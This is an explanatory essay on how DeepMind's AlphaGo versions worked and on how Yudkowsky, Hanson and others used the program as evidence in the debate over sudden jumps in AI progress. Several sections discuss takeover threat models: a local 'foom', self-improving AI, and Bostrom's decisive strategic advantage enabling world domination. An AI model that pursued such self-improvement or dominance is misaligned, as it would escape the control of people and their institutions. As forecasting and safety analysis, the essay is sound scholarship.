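# AlphaGo's 2016 victory as evidence about sudden jumps in AI progress

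## What AlphaGo did, and what a discontinuity in AI progress would be

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) company that Google bought in 2014, built it. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. The match soon became evidence in a dispute over whether AI progress comes gradually or in sudden jumps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, took the win as a sign that capability can leap ahead inside a single company. The economist Robin Hanson saw an ordinary jump in a narrow product. Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, and Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems safe, attributed much of the result to computing power and to a level of effort that Go had never attracted before. They disagree partly about how the program worked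 and partly about what counts as a "jump".

### Go before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. No information is hidden and chance plays no part, so every position is either a win or a loss under perfect play from both sides. In principle, a computer could find out which by following every continuation to its end. With $b$ legal moves per position and games of $d$ moves, there are about $b^d$ continuations. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, puts $b$ at about 35 and $d$ at about 80 for chess, and at about 250 and 150 for Go. That gives roughly $10^{123}$ sequences for chess and $10^{360}$ for Go, too many for any machine to go through in either game.

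Programmers therefore shrink the tree. They can cut its depth by stopping after some moves and estimating who is ahead, which was enough for superhuman chess, checkers and Othello. In chess, simply counting the remaining pieces gives a rough estimate. Go has no similarly simple estimate, because all stones are alike and whether a group survives may depend on a fight dozens of moves away. Researchers widely thought that a good evaluation function for Go was out of reach. Programmers can also cut the tree's breadth by considering only moves that a rule, called a "policy", marks as likely.

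Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, gets round the evaluation problem by sampling. To judge a position, the program runs many "rollouts", in which it plays the game to the end with quick, half-random moves, and counts how often each side wins. The search keeps a tree of the positions it has examined. Each simulation moves down this tree, preferring moves that have done well but giving some extra weight to moves it has rarely tried. At the bottom it adds a new position, runs a rollout from there, and updates the average result for every move along the path. With more simulations, the search spends more of its time on good sequences of moves, and with unlimited time it would converge on perfect play.

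By 2015 the best programs, the commercial Crazy Stone and Zen, combined this search with policies that predicted human experts' moves, which narrowed the search to a few candidates. The policies were simple weighted sums of board features. Both programs had reached 6 dan, a strong amateur rank, on the online Go server KGS.

### Dan, stones and Elo

A Go player starts in the kyu grades, which count down to 1 kyu, and then enters the amateur dan grades, which count up. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9, with much smaller steps. The weaker player in a game may start with extra stones on the board, and each of these handicap stones makes up for a gap of about one amateur dan.

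The Elo scale works with expected wins instead. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A should win a share

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

of their games. A lead of 230 points gives $1/(1 + 10^{-0.575})$, or 79%, and Silver and colleagues equate that with roughly one amateur dan on KGS. (Their methods section prints the formula with $e$ in place of 10, but the 79% comes out only with 10.) On this conversion a lead of two dan is 460 points and wins 93% of games, and a lead of four dan is 920 points and wins 99.5%. Past that point an even match reveals very little about the size of the gap, since the stronger side wins practically everything. Handicap games are more informative there.

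### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, as earlier Go programs had, but guided it with deep convolutional neural networks instead of weighted sums. These networks had recently brought large gains in image recognition, and AlphaGo gave them the board as a 19 × 19 image. DeepMind built the system in stages.

The first stage was a 13-layer policy network trained on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games by strong KGS players. The network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the move the human chose. After about three weeks of training, it picked the expert's move in 57.0% of positions it had not been trained on, against 44.4% for the best result from other research groups. DeepMind also trained a much cruder policy for rollouts, which matched the expert only 24.2% of the time but chose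 a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full network.

The second stage trained a copy of the policy network to win games rather than predict expert moves. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game the procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less. After a day of self-play, the network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The previous best network of this kind, trained only on human games, had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

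The third stage produced a usable evaluation function, which researchers had thought intractable. This value network takes a position and outputs a single number, its estimate of who will win. DeepMind first trained it on positions from human games. Neighbouring positions from one game differ by a single stone but share the same result, and the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on new positions. DeepMind then had the self-play network generate 30 million new games and took one position from each. The errors were then 0.226 and 0.234, so almost all of the memorising had gone. One pass through the value network came close to the accuracy of rollouts in which the self-play network played both sides, and used a fifteen-thousandth of the computation.

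During a game, the search puts the pieces together. Each move $a$ from a position $s$ carries an average result so far, $Q(s,a)$, a visit count, $N(s,a)$, and the probability that the policy network gave it, $P(s,a)$. Each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.4 and another 0.1. After nine visits, the favourite's bonus is proportional to 0.4/10, or 0.04, while the untried move's is still proportional to 0.1. Unless the favourite's results are clearly better, the next simulation tries the other move. The search evaluates each new position with both the value network and a fast rollout, then averages the two results. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

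With this mixed evaluation, AlphaGo won at least 95% of its games against variants that lacked one of the parts, though even the variant without rollouts beat every other Go program. Surprisingly, the policy network that imitated humans worked better inside the search than the stronger one from self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. Most of the ingredients were not new in 2015. Tree search was nine years old, and two groups, one of them at DeepMind, had already trained convolutional networks to predict Go moves. DeepMind contributed the value network and the way of combining everything at scale.

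### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. By the rules of thumb above, four stones offset about four dan and a 77% win rate is worth nearly one more, which puts AlphaGo about five dan ahead of Crazy Stone.

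On 5–9 October 2015, a version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines, now known as AlphaGo Fan, played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the last three European championships. It won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. The two also played five faster, informal games, and Fan Hui won two of them. DeepMind kept the match secret until late January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper.

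AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol five months after the Fan Hui match, had much the same design. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* lists the differences: larger networks with more training, faster chips, and a value network trained on games played by the full AlphaGo system, including its search, rather than by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated this value-network training several times, so that a better player produced better training games. In January 2017 the next version, AlphaGo Master, beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player. Course notes from the University of Alberta give the score as 3–0, but date the match to March.

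*Nature* published the paper on AlphaGo Zero on 19 October 2017. This version never saw a human game. It had only the rules, the positions of the stones (with the recent history of the board) and the games it played against itself, starting from random moves. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the rollouts disappeared. The larger change was to put the search inside the training loop. In each position the network outputs move probabilities $p$ and a predicted result $v$. A search of 1,600 simulations then turns these into improved move probabilities $\pi$, and the program plays on until the game has a winner $z$ (+1 or −1). Training minimises

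$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one, the second pulls the network's instincts towards the conclusions of the search, and the third keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the loop repeats.

AlphaGo Lee took several months to train, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. As a control, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same architecture on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within the first 24 hours of training.

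### What counts as a discontinuity

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, with later updates), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation". The group measures a discontinuity in years, by subtracting the time the gain took from the time it would have taken at the old rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that has been rising by two units a year and has reached 600. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

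AI Impacts calls a jump "moderate" if it is worth ten to a hundred years of progress, "large" if it is worth a hundred or more, and "substantial" if it is worth at least ten. Computer chess had a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years, which is too small to count as substantial. A discontinuity is "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-formed trend. When data are sparse or erratic, a point can lie far from the best-guess line without being surprising. AI Impacts also excludes obscure measures and those that have only just started from zero. For example, the first scooter of a given brand is an infinite advance in the number of such scooters, but this is uninformative.

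Measured this way, the size of a discontinuity depends as much on how slow the old trend was as on how big the advance is. Suppose a new Go program arrives two years after the previous record-holder and is five dan stronger. It is three years ahead of schedule if programs had been gaining one dan a year, but 23 years ahead if they had been gaining one dan every five years. AI Impacts also leaves the analyst to judge where the trend begins, what shape it has and which measure to plot.

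A jump of this kind is easy to confuse with a change in the pace of progress. Progress may return to its old pace after a jump, or the pace may change, with or without a jump. Both changed in 1987 with the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇. AI Impacts puts it 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum superconducting temperature, and the pace of records rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Land speed records are closer to a pure change of pace. Around the first jet-propelled car, the pace rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, yet no record is ten or more years ahead of a single straight line through the whole series (jumps of 12 to 25 years do appear if one breaks the series into several lines). AI Impacts generally recognises a new, faster trend only at its third data point. DeepMind produced four versions of AlphaGo in about two years, so the later ones look like either further jumps or ordinary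 progress on a steeper trend line, depending on when one redraws the line.

Surprise depends on what observers expected, not on whether an advance departed from the past trend. Silver and colleagues described a win over a professional as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away", but such expectations can be wrong when nobody has plotted the trend. An advance can also be far ahead of the trend without surprising people. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai was about 30 years ahead of the trend for freestanding structures, but its height probably didn't surprise anyone who had watched its construction.

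How quickly programs pass through the range of human skill, from ordinary players to the best, depends on the pace of improvement and the width of that range. Programs can cross it quickly without a sudden jump; one that steadily gains 1,000 Elo points a year crosses a 2,000-point range in two years. In fifteen months, AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui, a professional well below the top, to beating the top professionals 60–0. That is fast, but on its own it doesn't show whether the first AlphaGo was above the trend.

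### Why it mattered to the argument over AI risk

The argument goes back to late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Both called this "foom", and their posts make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected a "local" foom, in which one project pulls ahead within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to stay distributed across many firms that trade with and copy one another. He opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to emerge able to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 but lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson thought good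 tools need a few key insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community. He listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead, including "lumpy" design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices, and a lack of leaks between rivals. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He thought this feedback explained why human brains came to dominate the world while Engelbart's team did not. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky later described the disagreement as one about "architecture", the basic design of a mind. He held that a better architecture had made most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, while Hanson gave more weight to accumulated knowledge and specialised components.

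In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that a faster takeoff makes it likelier that a single project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to let it achieve complete world domination. "Takeoff" is his term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the leading project is six months ahead of the next, it finishes a week-long takeoff before its rival has begun, but in a ten-year takeoff the two go through nearly all of it side by side, with time to copy, bargain or intervene. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, adds that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for expecting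 such a discontinuity convincing, and called the question open. It said it would consider one more likely if it saw at least one substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress, on a measure that people had already been working to improve.

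## Yudkowsky: a sudden gain made inside one company

Yudkowsky wrote about AlphaGo in January 2016, when DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat, during the Lee Sedol match that March, and when the AlphaGo Zero paper came out in October 2017. The January post is mostly about how close general AI might be. The later two are about how fast AI improves and whether one group can make the improvement alone.

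### January 2016: a sign about timelines

A member of the forum Hubski, now listed as user-inactivated, copied the January post into a thread about the match. In it, Yudkowsky says that people sometimes ask him for signs that AGI might be near, and that laypeople are alarmed too easily. He counts AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui as such a sign, but not self-driving cars or Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

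The difference, in his view, was the method. Chess-style search works poorly for Go, and human masters play largely by intuition. He attributed that intuition to a learning algorithm in the human cortex that happens to generalise well. AlphaGo's networks seemed to do a similar job, and even without search they played about as well as good search-based programs. DeepMind had also shown that one network design could learn many different Atari video games. Yudkowsky thought these results suggested that human intelligence is "not that complicated" and that current algorithms were touching on its foundations. He did not claim that deep learning would lead to AGI.

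In the post, Yudkowsky also said he thought AlphaGo was evidence that new algorithms can produce sudden gains even when no AI is improving itself, contrary to the view that progress always follows a smooth exponential. He said DeepMind's researchers had observed a break of at least ten years from the trend in computer Go. This slightly misstates their paper, which gave a decade as how far away people had thought such a win was, not as a departure from a measured trend.

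Yudkowsky said the next sign to watch for was a similar jump in machine programming, short of human level but including things that people had considered impossibly hard for AI. He also said he had told people privately that a neural program far above trend at Go would be a warning sign, which is a weaker claim than saying he had expected one.

### March 2016: rapid gain and local gain

Yudkowsky (2016) wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* after the second game in Seoul. Much of the post concerns how superhuman play looks to human experts, and he then turns to speed and locality. After AlphaGo lost game 4, he added a note calling the post "at least partially invalidated". His arguments about speed and locality don't depend on the part he withdrew.

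Under the heading of "rapid capability gain", Yudkowsky answered Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that it had taken only five months, the time between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches, to get from landing one person on Mars to Mars being overpopulated. He then imagined this happening again, with a company that gets an exciting result from a more general algorithm, adds a lot of researchers and computing power, and five months later has something much more consequential. He expected such jumps to become larger, because more powerful AI depends more on big insights, and because each new insight can immediately use all the hardware that has accumulated by then.

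For the argument to fit the dates, I would separate AlphaGo's gain over rival programs from its gain between the matches.

AlphaGo was already about five dan ahead of Crazy Stone in October 2015, so any insight behind that lead came earlier. In the five months between the matches, DeepMind mostly enlarged and retrained its existing design. The progress in those months shows how much a well-funded team can improve a working design, but it is little evidence of how suddenly the design was developed.

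"Local capability gain" is the more important argument, and it dates from the 2008 debate. In *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality*, posted on 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that AI projects would find it hard to trade "cognitive content", or what their systems had learned. Even two AIs with the same design would store what they learned about apples in effectively different languages. Developers would find it easier to have their own system relearn the material from standard examples. Improvements to a system's code would also be hard to transfer, so a project's gains would stay inside it. Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that "visionaries" always take incompatible approaches, while commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. He expected AI designs to converge as the technology matured, which would make sharing easier.

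DeepMind worked much as Yudkowsky had described. It took a standard set of examples, the 160,000 KGS games, and had its networks do the learning themselves. As far as Yudkowsky knew, it didn't collaborate with any company that sold Go programs, and it used very few of the refinements in the best open-source ones. It did reuse Monte Carlo tree search, which everyone in the field knew. He saw the same pattern in DeepMind's Atari system, which learned dozens of games from screen pixels without a team of experts for each game. He also recalled Hanson's explanation that AI companies weren't trading components in 2008 because AI was still so bad. By 2016 AI was better, and DeepMind still hadn't needed to trade components.

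This is decent evidence about how DeepMind built AlphaGo, but it tests Hanson's prediction only weakly, because AlphaGo was a research project and Hanson had predicted convergence among commercial products. Yudkowsky also stressed that DeepMind got ahead even though it had published its method. But *Nature* published the paper in late January and the match began in March, so rivals had about six weeks to build and train a copy.

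A large gap between competitors in Go isn't obviously surprising on Hanson's view either. His 2008 list of conditions that widen such gaps, in Hanson and Yudkowsky, starts with unequal resources, and in computer Go a Google subsidiary was competing with the makers of a few small commercial programs. Yudkowsky had added "structure variance" to the list, meaning that competitors with more varied designs will vary more in performance. AlphaGo fits that condition too, since it used deep networks where its rivals used weighted sums. The result would be stronger evidence against Hanson's view if most of the gain came from one or two insights. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. Whether AlphaGo was such an innovation depends on how much of its strength came from computing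 power and effort, a question Brundage and Christiano address.

### October 2017: discarding human knowledge

In the March post, Yudkowsky mentioned that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had suggested the company might next train a program without any human games. DeepMind did so with AlphaGo Zero, and Yudkowsky based a new argument on it.

The argument concerns accumulated knowledge, or "content", as opposed to architecture. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this in a live debate in June 2011, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes the main passages. Yudkowsky argued that humans outcompete other animals because their architecture lets them develop such knowledge in the first place. Hanson imagined giving some humans a better mental architecture and leaving them in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He thought the rest of humanity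 would still outcompete them because it had much more accumulated knowledge.

AlphaGo Zero is fairly close to Hanson's forest experiment, restricted to Go. The program learned without drawing on centuries of human play, and it still beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Yudkowsky emphasised that performance had gone up after DeepMind threw away all human Go knowledge. As he understood Hanson, this kind of knowledge was supposed to be the barrier to rapid gains across many domains. He summed up his old position as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". These words are probably a paraphrase, since the copy on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website introduces them with "I said" but the LessWrong copy has "I was like".

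The 100–0 score can't isolate the effect of removing human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a new architecture. DeepMind's control experiment held the architecture constant, and within a day the self-taught player overtook a network trained on human games. This shows that self-play beat imitation, but not that a program would do worse if it started with human games and then switched to self-play.

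Yudkowsky also pointed out that people had needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. This comparison mixes speed with efficiency, or how much a player learns from each game. A reader of Yudkowsky's LessWrong post estimated that a serious player who plays two games a day for 60 years plays about 44,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its three days, or about 110 times as many. The same reader also compared the program with all Go players in history and found it a million times more efficient. Others objected that the number of games is a poor measure, because people also learn from Go problems and from discussing games. Needing a hundred lifetimes of practice hardly matters in Go, where a computer can simulate the practice in days, but it would matter a lot for a skill that requires slow or expensive experiments.

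Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. He argued that anyone relying on this reply must assume that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast AI would find hard to learn, that humans gathered these facts over centuries, and that an AI can't quickly learn them from humans. He found the last part implausible because people learn such facts from one another all the time. He wanted his opponents to write the assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

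Later systems provide evidence for both sides. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts AlphaGo Zero in Yudkowsky's favour if the dispute is reduced to whether human content matters. But it points out that DeepMind's StarCraft II program needed human data to get started, and that developers train general systems such as GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, on a significant fraction of everything people have written. So human content matters a great deal for the broadest systems, as Hanson would expect. But these systems absorbed it in a single training process with a fairly simple architecture, which the last part of Yudkowsky's "assumption" rules out.

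### The premises and the inference

Taken together, the March and October posts rest on five premises, most of which bear on a specific disagreement from 2008:

1. **Speed.** Go programs went from never having beaten a professional on even terms to far beyond all professionals in two years. This bears on whether capability can rise abruptly.
2. **Locality.** One company did it without buying components or trading with rivals. This bears on Hanson's expectation that progress would be spread across many firms.
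3. **Content.** The strongest version used no human games. This bears on whether accumulated knowledge holds back a newcomer with a better architecture.
4. **Simplicity.** AlphaGo Zero replaced two networks with one and dropped the rollouts, yet it played better. This bears on how many ideas a powerful system needs. Yudkowsky had guessed that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human level, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones.
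5. **No self-improvement.** DeepMind's engineers designed each version, and none of the versions had general intelligence.

The argument is that the first four facts are less likely if Hanson's view is true than if Yudkowsky's is, so they are evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The fifth premise extends the argument to AGI. If progress in AGI will be slow, specific to each domain and dependent on a large market, then progress in systems that lack general intelligence shouldn't already be fast, simple and confined to one lab. This step assumes that Go resembles the broader case in relevant ways, which Hanson denies.

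In AlphaGo Zero's training, each improved network produces better games for the next round. This loop improves only the program's Go, not the learning algorithm, the network design or the chips, so it isn't a counterexample to the fifth premise. Most of Yudkowsky's case for foom in 2008 was about an AI that gets better at making AI better, and he offers AlphaGo as evidence about speed and locality without that process. AlphaGo Zero's development was also much slower than foom in his original sense, which meant weeks or hours. One training run took three days, but years of human design work came before it.

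Yudkowsky suggested that nobody else could simply build AlphaGo Zero either because Google had specialised chips, called Tensor Processing Units, that weren't generally available, or because DeepMind had unusual expertise in using existing ideas. Either advantage would put one lab ahead, as the locality premise requires, but a lead from chips is a lead in resources and doesn't support his claim about architecture.

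### What the lost bet does to the case

At the end of the October post, Yudkowsky says that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and that he "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He explains that reality was more extreme than his own position on the spectrum between himself and Hanson.

This sounds like a concession that sinks the argument, but it doesn't have to be one. Let $Y$ and $H$ stand for Yudkowsky's and Hanson's models, and $E$ for what happened in Go. Then

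$$\frac{P(Y \mid E)}{P(H \mid E)} = \frac{P(Y)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid Y)}{P(E \mid H)}.$$

Suppose Yudkowsky's model gave the event a 5% chance and Hanson's gave it 1%. Both failed to predict it, but the odds still shift towards Yudkowsky by a factor of five. If both gave it 5%, the odds stay the same. If Hanson's gave it 10%, because his model always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly, the odds shift towards Hanson by a factor of two. The admission shows that Yudkowsky's probability was low, but the event favours him only if Hanson's was lower. Neither man had published a probability for anything like AlphaGo, so everyone has had to estimate these numbers after the fact.

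The admission leaves Yudkowsky's case stronger on locality and content than on speed. He bet against the gain coming so fast, so he can't count its speed as a forecasting success. His 2008 argument about locality was that if an AI project makes a large gain, the gain will tend to stay inside the project, and the project won't have assembled it from traded parts. He could be right about that without foreseeing when the gain would come.

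Views of AI progress may also not all lie on a single line from Hanson to Yudkowsky. A result beyond Yudkowsky's end of that line is closer to his view than to Hanson's, but a third model might have predicted it better than either. Comparing the two would then do little to show which view to adopt. The obvious candidate for a third model is an explanation based on computing power and effort.

### The later claim about deep learning

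Yudkowsky later applied the same reasoning to deep learning in general. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him saying, in a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that reality had proved to be "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. By his account, Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many domains, while Yudkowsky had expected complex architectures to generalise across domains. GPT-3 had a simpler architecture than he had expected and generalised more.

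The review did not find this prediction in the text of the debate. Yudkowsky had said that human-level AI would work across domains and that a few insights would be enough to build it, but he hadn't clearly said that simple architectures would generalise well. The review grants that the general feel of his writing suggested this, and that simple networks now do many things across domains.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a more limited comparison in a comment under Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero post. He thought much of the post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple standard architecture with a lot of computing power beat many specialised algorithms, then improved substantially when OpenAI made it bigger. He was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead of the others, and a year later he put GPT-3's lead at one or two years.

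Of the evidence, the role of computing power fits Yudkowsky's claim worst. During the debate, he consistently treated algorithms as more important than hardware, and he estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that someone who believed him would have been extremely surprised by the years from 2012 to 2020, when the computation that developers used for machine learning runs doubled about every six months and most of the gains depended on it.

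## Hanson: narrow products often improve in jumps, broad systems do not

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky in March 2016, after the two had argued about AlphaGo on Facebook. He was willing to grant that a small team had made the program and that its gains had come in a jump. But he said that this often happens with products, and that human-level AI would be much broader than any product.

### The argument from scope

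Hanson starts with a single firm, where a small team can work in secret, share little with rivals and still greatly improve one product. He calls innovation "lumpy" when the gain for a given effort varies widely, so that one idea sometimes makes a big difference. Big lumps are rare even within a firm. Most of the value comes from many small improvements, and most of those come from detailed practice rather than abstract theory.

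A nation combines the work of many such teams. An idea that transforms one firm's product barely changes the nation's output, so nations grow much more steadily than firms. Sharing also matters more for nations, because a secretive team may do well, but a big nation that closed its borders would hurt itself a lot.

Hanson thinks software follows the same pattern. A broad system, such as an operating system with many tools, needs a much larger team than a narrow program, and each innovation makes less difference to its overall performance. A Go program has about the scope of a typical software product, so AlphaGo's jump isn't obviously an outlier for software. AGI, as Hanson defines it, would have near-human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy. That is closer to the scope of a nation, so he still expects progress toward AGI to be spread across many firms, as he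 did in 2008.

A small calculation shows how the averaging works. Suppose a program does one task and an innovation makes it ten times better. Now put that task among a hundred equally weighted tasks and leave the other 99 unchanged. Average performance rises from 1 to

$$\frac{99 \times 1 + 10}{100} = 1.09,$$

a gain of 9%. If "ten times better" means ten times faster, and a job requires all hundred tasks in sequence, the total time falls by only 0.9%.

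Averaging also makes progress steadier. Suppose each task independently has a 5% chance of a tenfold jump this year. A firm with one task will probably see no jump. Across the hundred tasks, about five should jump, which would raise the average by about 45%. There is roughly a three-in-four chance that between three and seven jump, which would raise the average by 27% to 63%.

This only works if the jumps are mostly independent. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of one task's gain and $\rho$ the correlation between the gains of any two tasks. The standard deviation of the average gain over $n$ tasks is then

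$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is about 1.96 times the starting performance. If the tasks are uncorrelated, the average over a hundred of them has a standard deviation of 0.20. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 0.65, and adding more tasks barely reduces it. If all the tasks jump together, the broad system is as lumpy as the single product.

So Hanson's conclusion requires both that AGI be broad and that innovations rarely bring large improvements to many tasks at once. He acknowledges this when he says that believers in a local foom must think small, secretive teams can produce innovations far more general and lumpy than usual, perhaps because AI depends more on mathematics and basic theory. One response to his 2019 interview gives a different reason to expect correlated jumps. Nearly all tasks might need near-human levels of a few underlying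 abilities, such as the ability to process culture. Once AI reached those levels, it would start beating people at many tasks at about the same time.

Human evolution is an awkward case for Hanson. In his interview with AI Impacts, he said that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that modest improvements in observing, imitating, controlling movement and speaking took humans past a threshold for accumulating culture. On this account, no great leap in brain design was needed, which supports him against Yudkowsky. But it also means that modest changes led to one species gaining an enormous lead across a very wide range of tasks. Hanson can reply that the lead came from the many small cultural innovations that followed, which people shared widely.

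### AlphaGo Zero as one more tool

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero had shown how little accumulated human knowledge mattered in Go. Hanson answered that computer science had long produced simple, general tools with superhuman performance. Computers sort lists better than people, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions using little more than matrix inversion. He counted AlphaGo Zero as a new tool of this kind, or something built from one, and praised its developers. But the existing tools hadn't come close to producing AGI, and he doubted this one was the last that AGI would need.

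He also clarified his claim that architecture isn't the key to AGI. Architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool, he said, but most real problems require complex combinations of simple tools, where the details matter more. A foom could still happen if a few obvious combinations of good tools were enough for nearly every task in the economy, because the team that found the last missing tool might then gain an enormous advantage. Hanson disagreed with this view but conceded that neither it nor his own "can be easily and clearly proven wrong".

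Hanson's claim was about the gap between one AI system and the rest of the world. He had already agreed that an AI-based economy could grow faster than today's. In his March 2018 post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he likewise expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but he expects that change to be spread across the world.

Commenters on Hanson's October reply objected that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence. One pointed out that earlier game programs had used complicated combinations of features to capture a game's structure, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed very little information specific to Go. This is a good objection to the comparison with sorting, because the new tool had replaced some of the complexity that Hanson thought broad systems needed. Hanson answered that he saw the change as going from $N$ simple general tools to $N+1$. He also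 denied that this tool gave a bigger advantage over a wider range of tasks than earlier ones had.

Hanson then compared AlphaGo Zero to a big terror attack. The attack is evidence that attacks have become more frequent, but every day without one is evidence the other way, and over the whole period the two may cancel out. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose big jumps in AI come at random, either once or twice a decade on average. If $k$ of them occur in a decade, the evidence favours the higher rate by a factor of

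$$\frac{2^k e^{-2}}{e^{-1}} = \frac{2^k}{e}.$$

The factor is 0.74 for one jump, which slightly favours the lower rate. It rises to 1.5 for two jumps and 5.9 for four. Hanson later said that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

The number of jumps depends on what counts as a separate one. One commenter thought AlphaGo Zero was a third or fourth data point, because neural networks had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games. Big jumps are fairly common if these were separate innovations. If they were applications of a single innovation, there were fewer jumps, but that one was much more general, and Hanson thinks such general jumps are rare too. The analogy is also about how often jumps happen, so a jump larger than any before it would still be evidence of how large they can get.

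### The dataset Hanson asked for

In his March 2016 reply, Hanson said a formal dataset of software projects and innovations would convince sceptics like him if it contained a group of AI programs that deviated significantly from the usual pattern, with more economic scope, more generality and lumpier gains. Researchers could then use statistics from the dataset to estimate the chance that one small team would end up with a large share of AGI's power and value.

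Nobody appears to have collected the data Hanson wanted, which would include ordinary small innovations as well as large ones, along with the scope of each. AI Impacts' list of discontinuities covers many technologies, but it records only unusual jumps in performance. A reader of his post mentioned a paper with part of this data for one program, which had recently beaten the best human players at Arimaa, a board game designed to be difficult for computers. The paper divides the program's gain of about 400 Elo points over the previous year among its developer's changes. A couple were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were small. If "a couple" means two, they account for around 40% of the gain. Progress on this narrow program was therefore quite lumpy, as Hanson would expect, but one game program can't show whether lumpiness falls as scope increases.

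In the March 2018 post, Hanson proposed an easier test, which was to check whether a few machine learning papers receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. He thought they should if machine learning progressed in bigger lumps than other fields. For comparison, he cited an article in *Science* in which the citation distributions for most disciplines lie on the same curve once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. He expected no great difference between machine learning and other fields, but he didn't run the test in the post.

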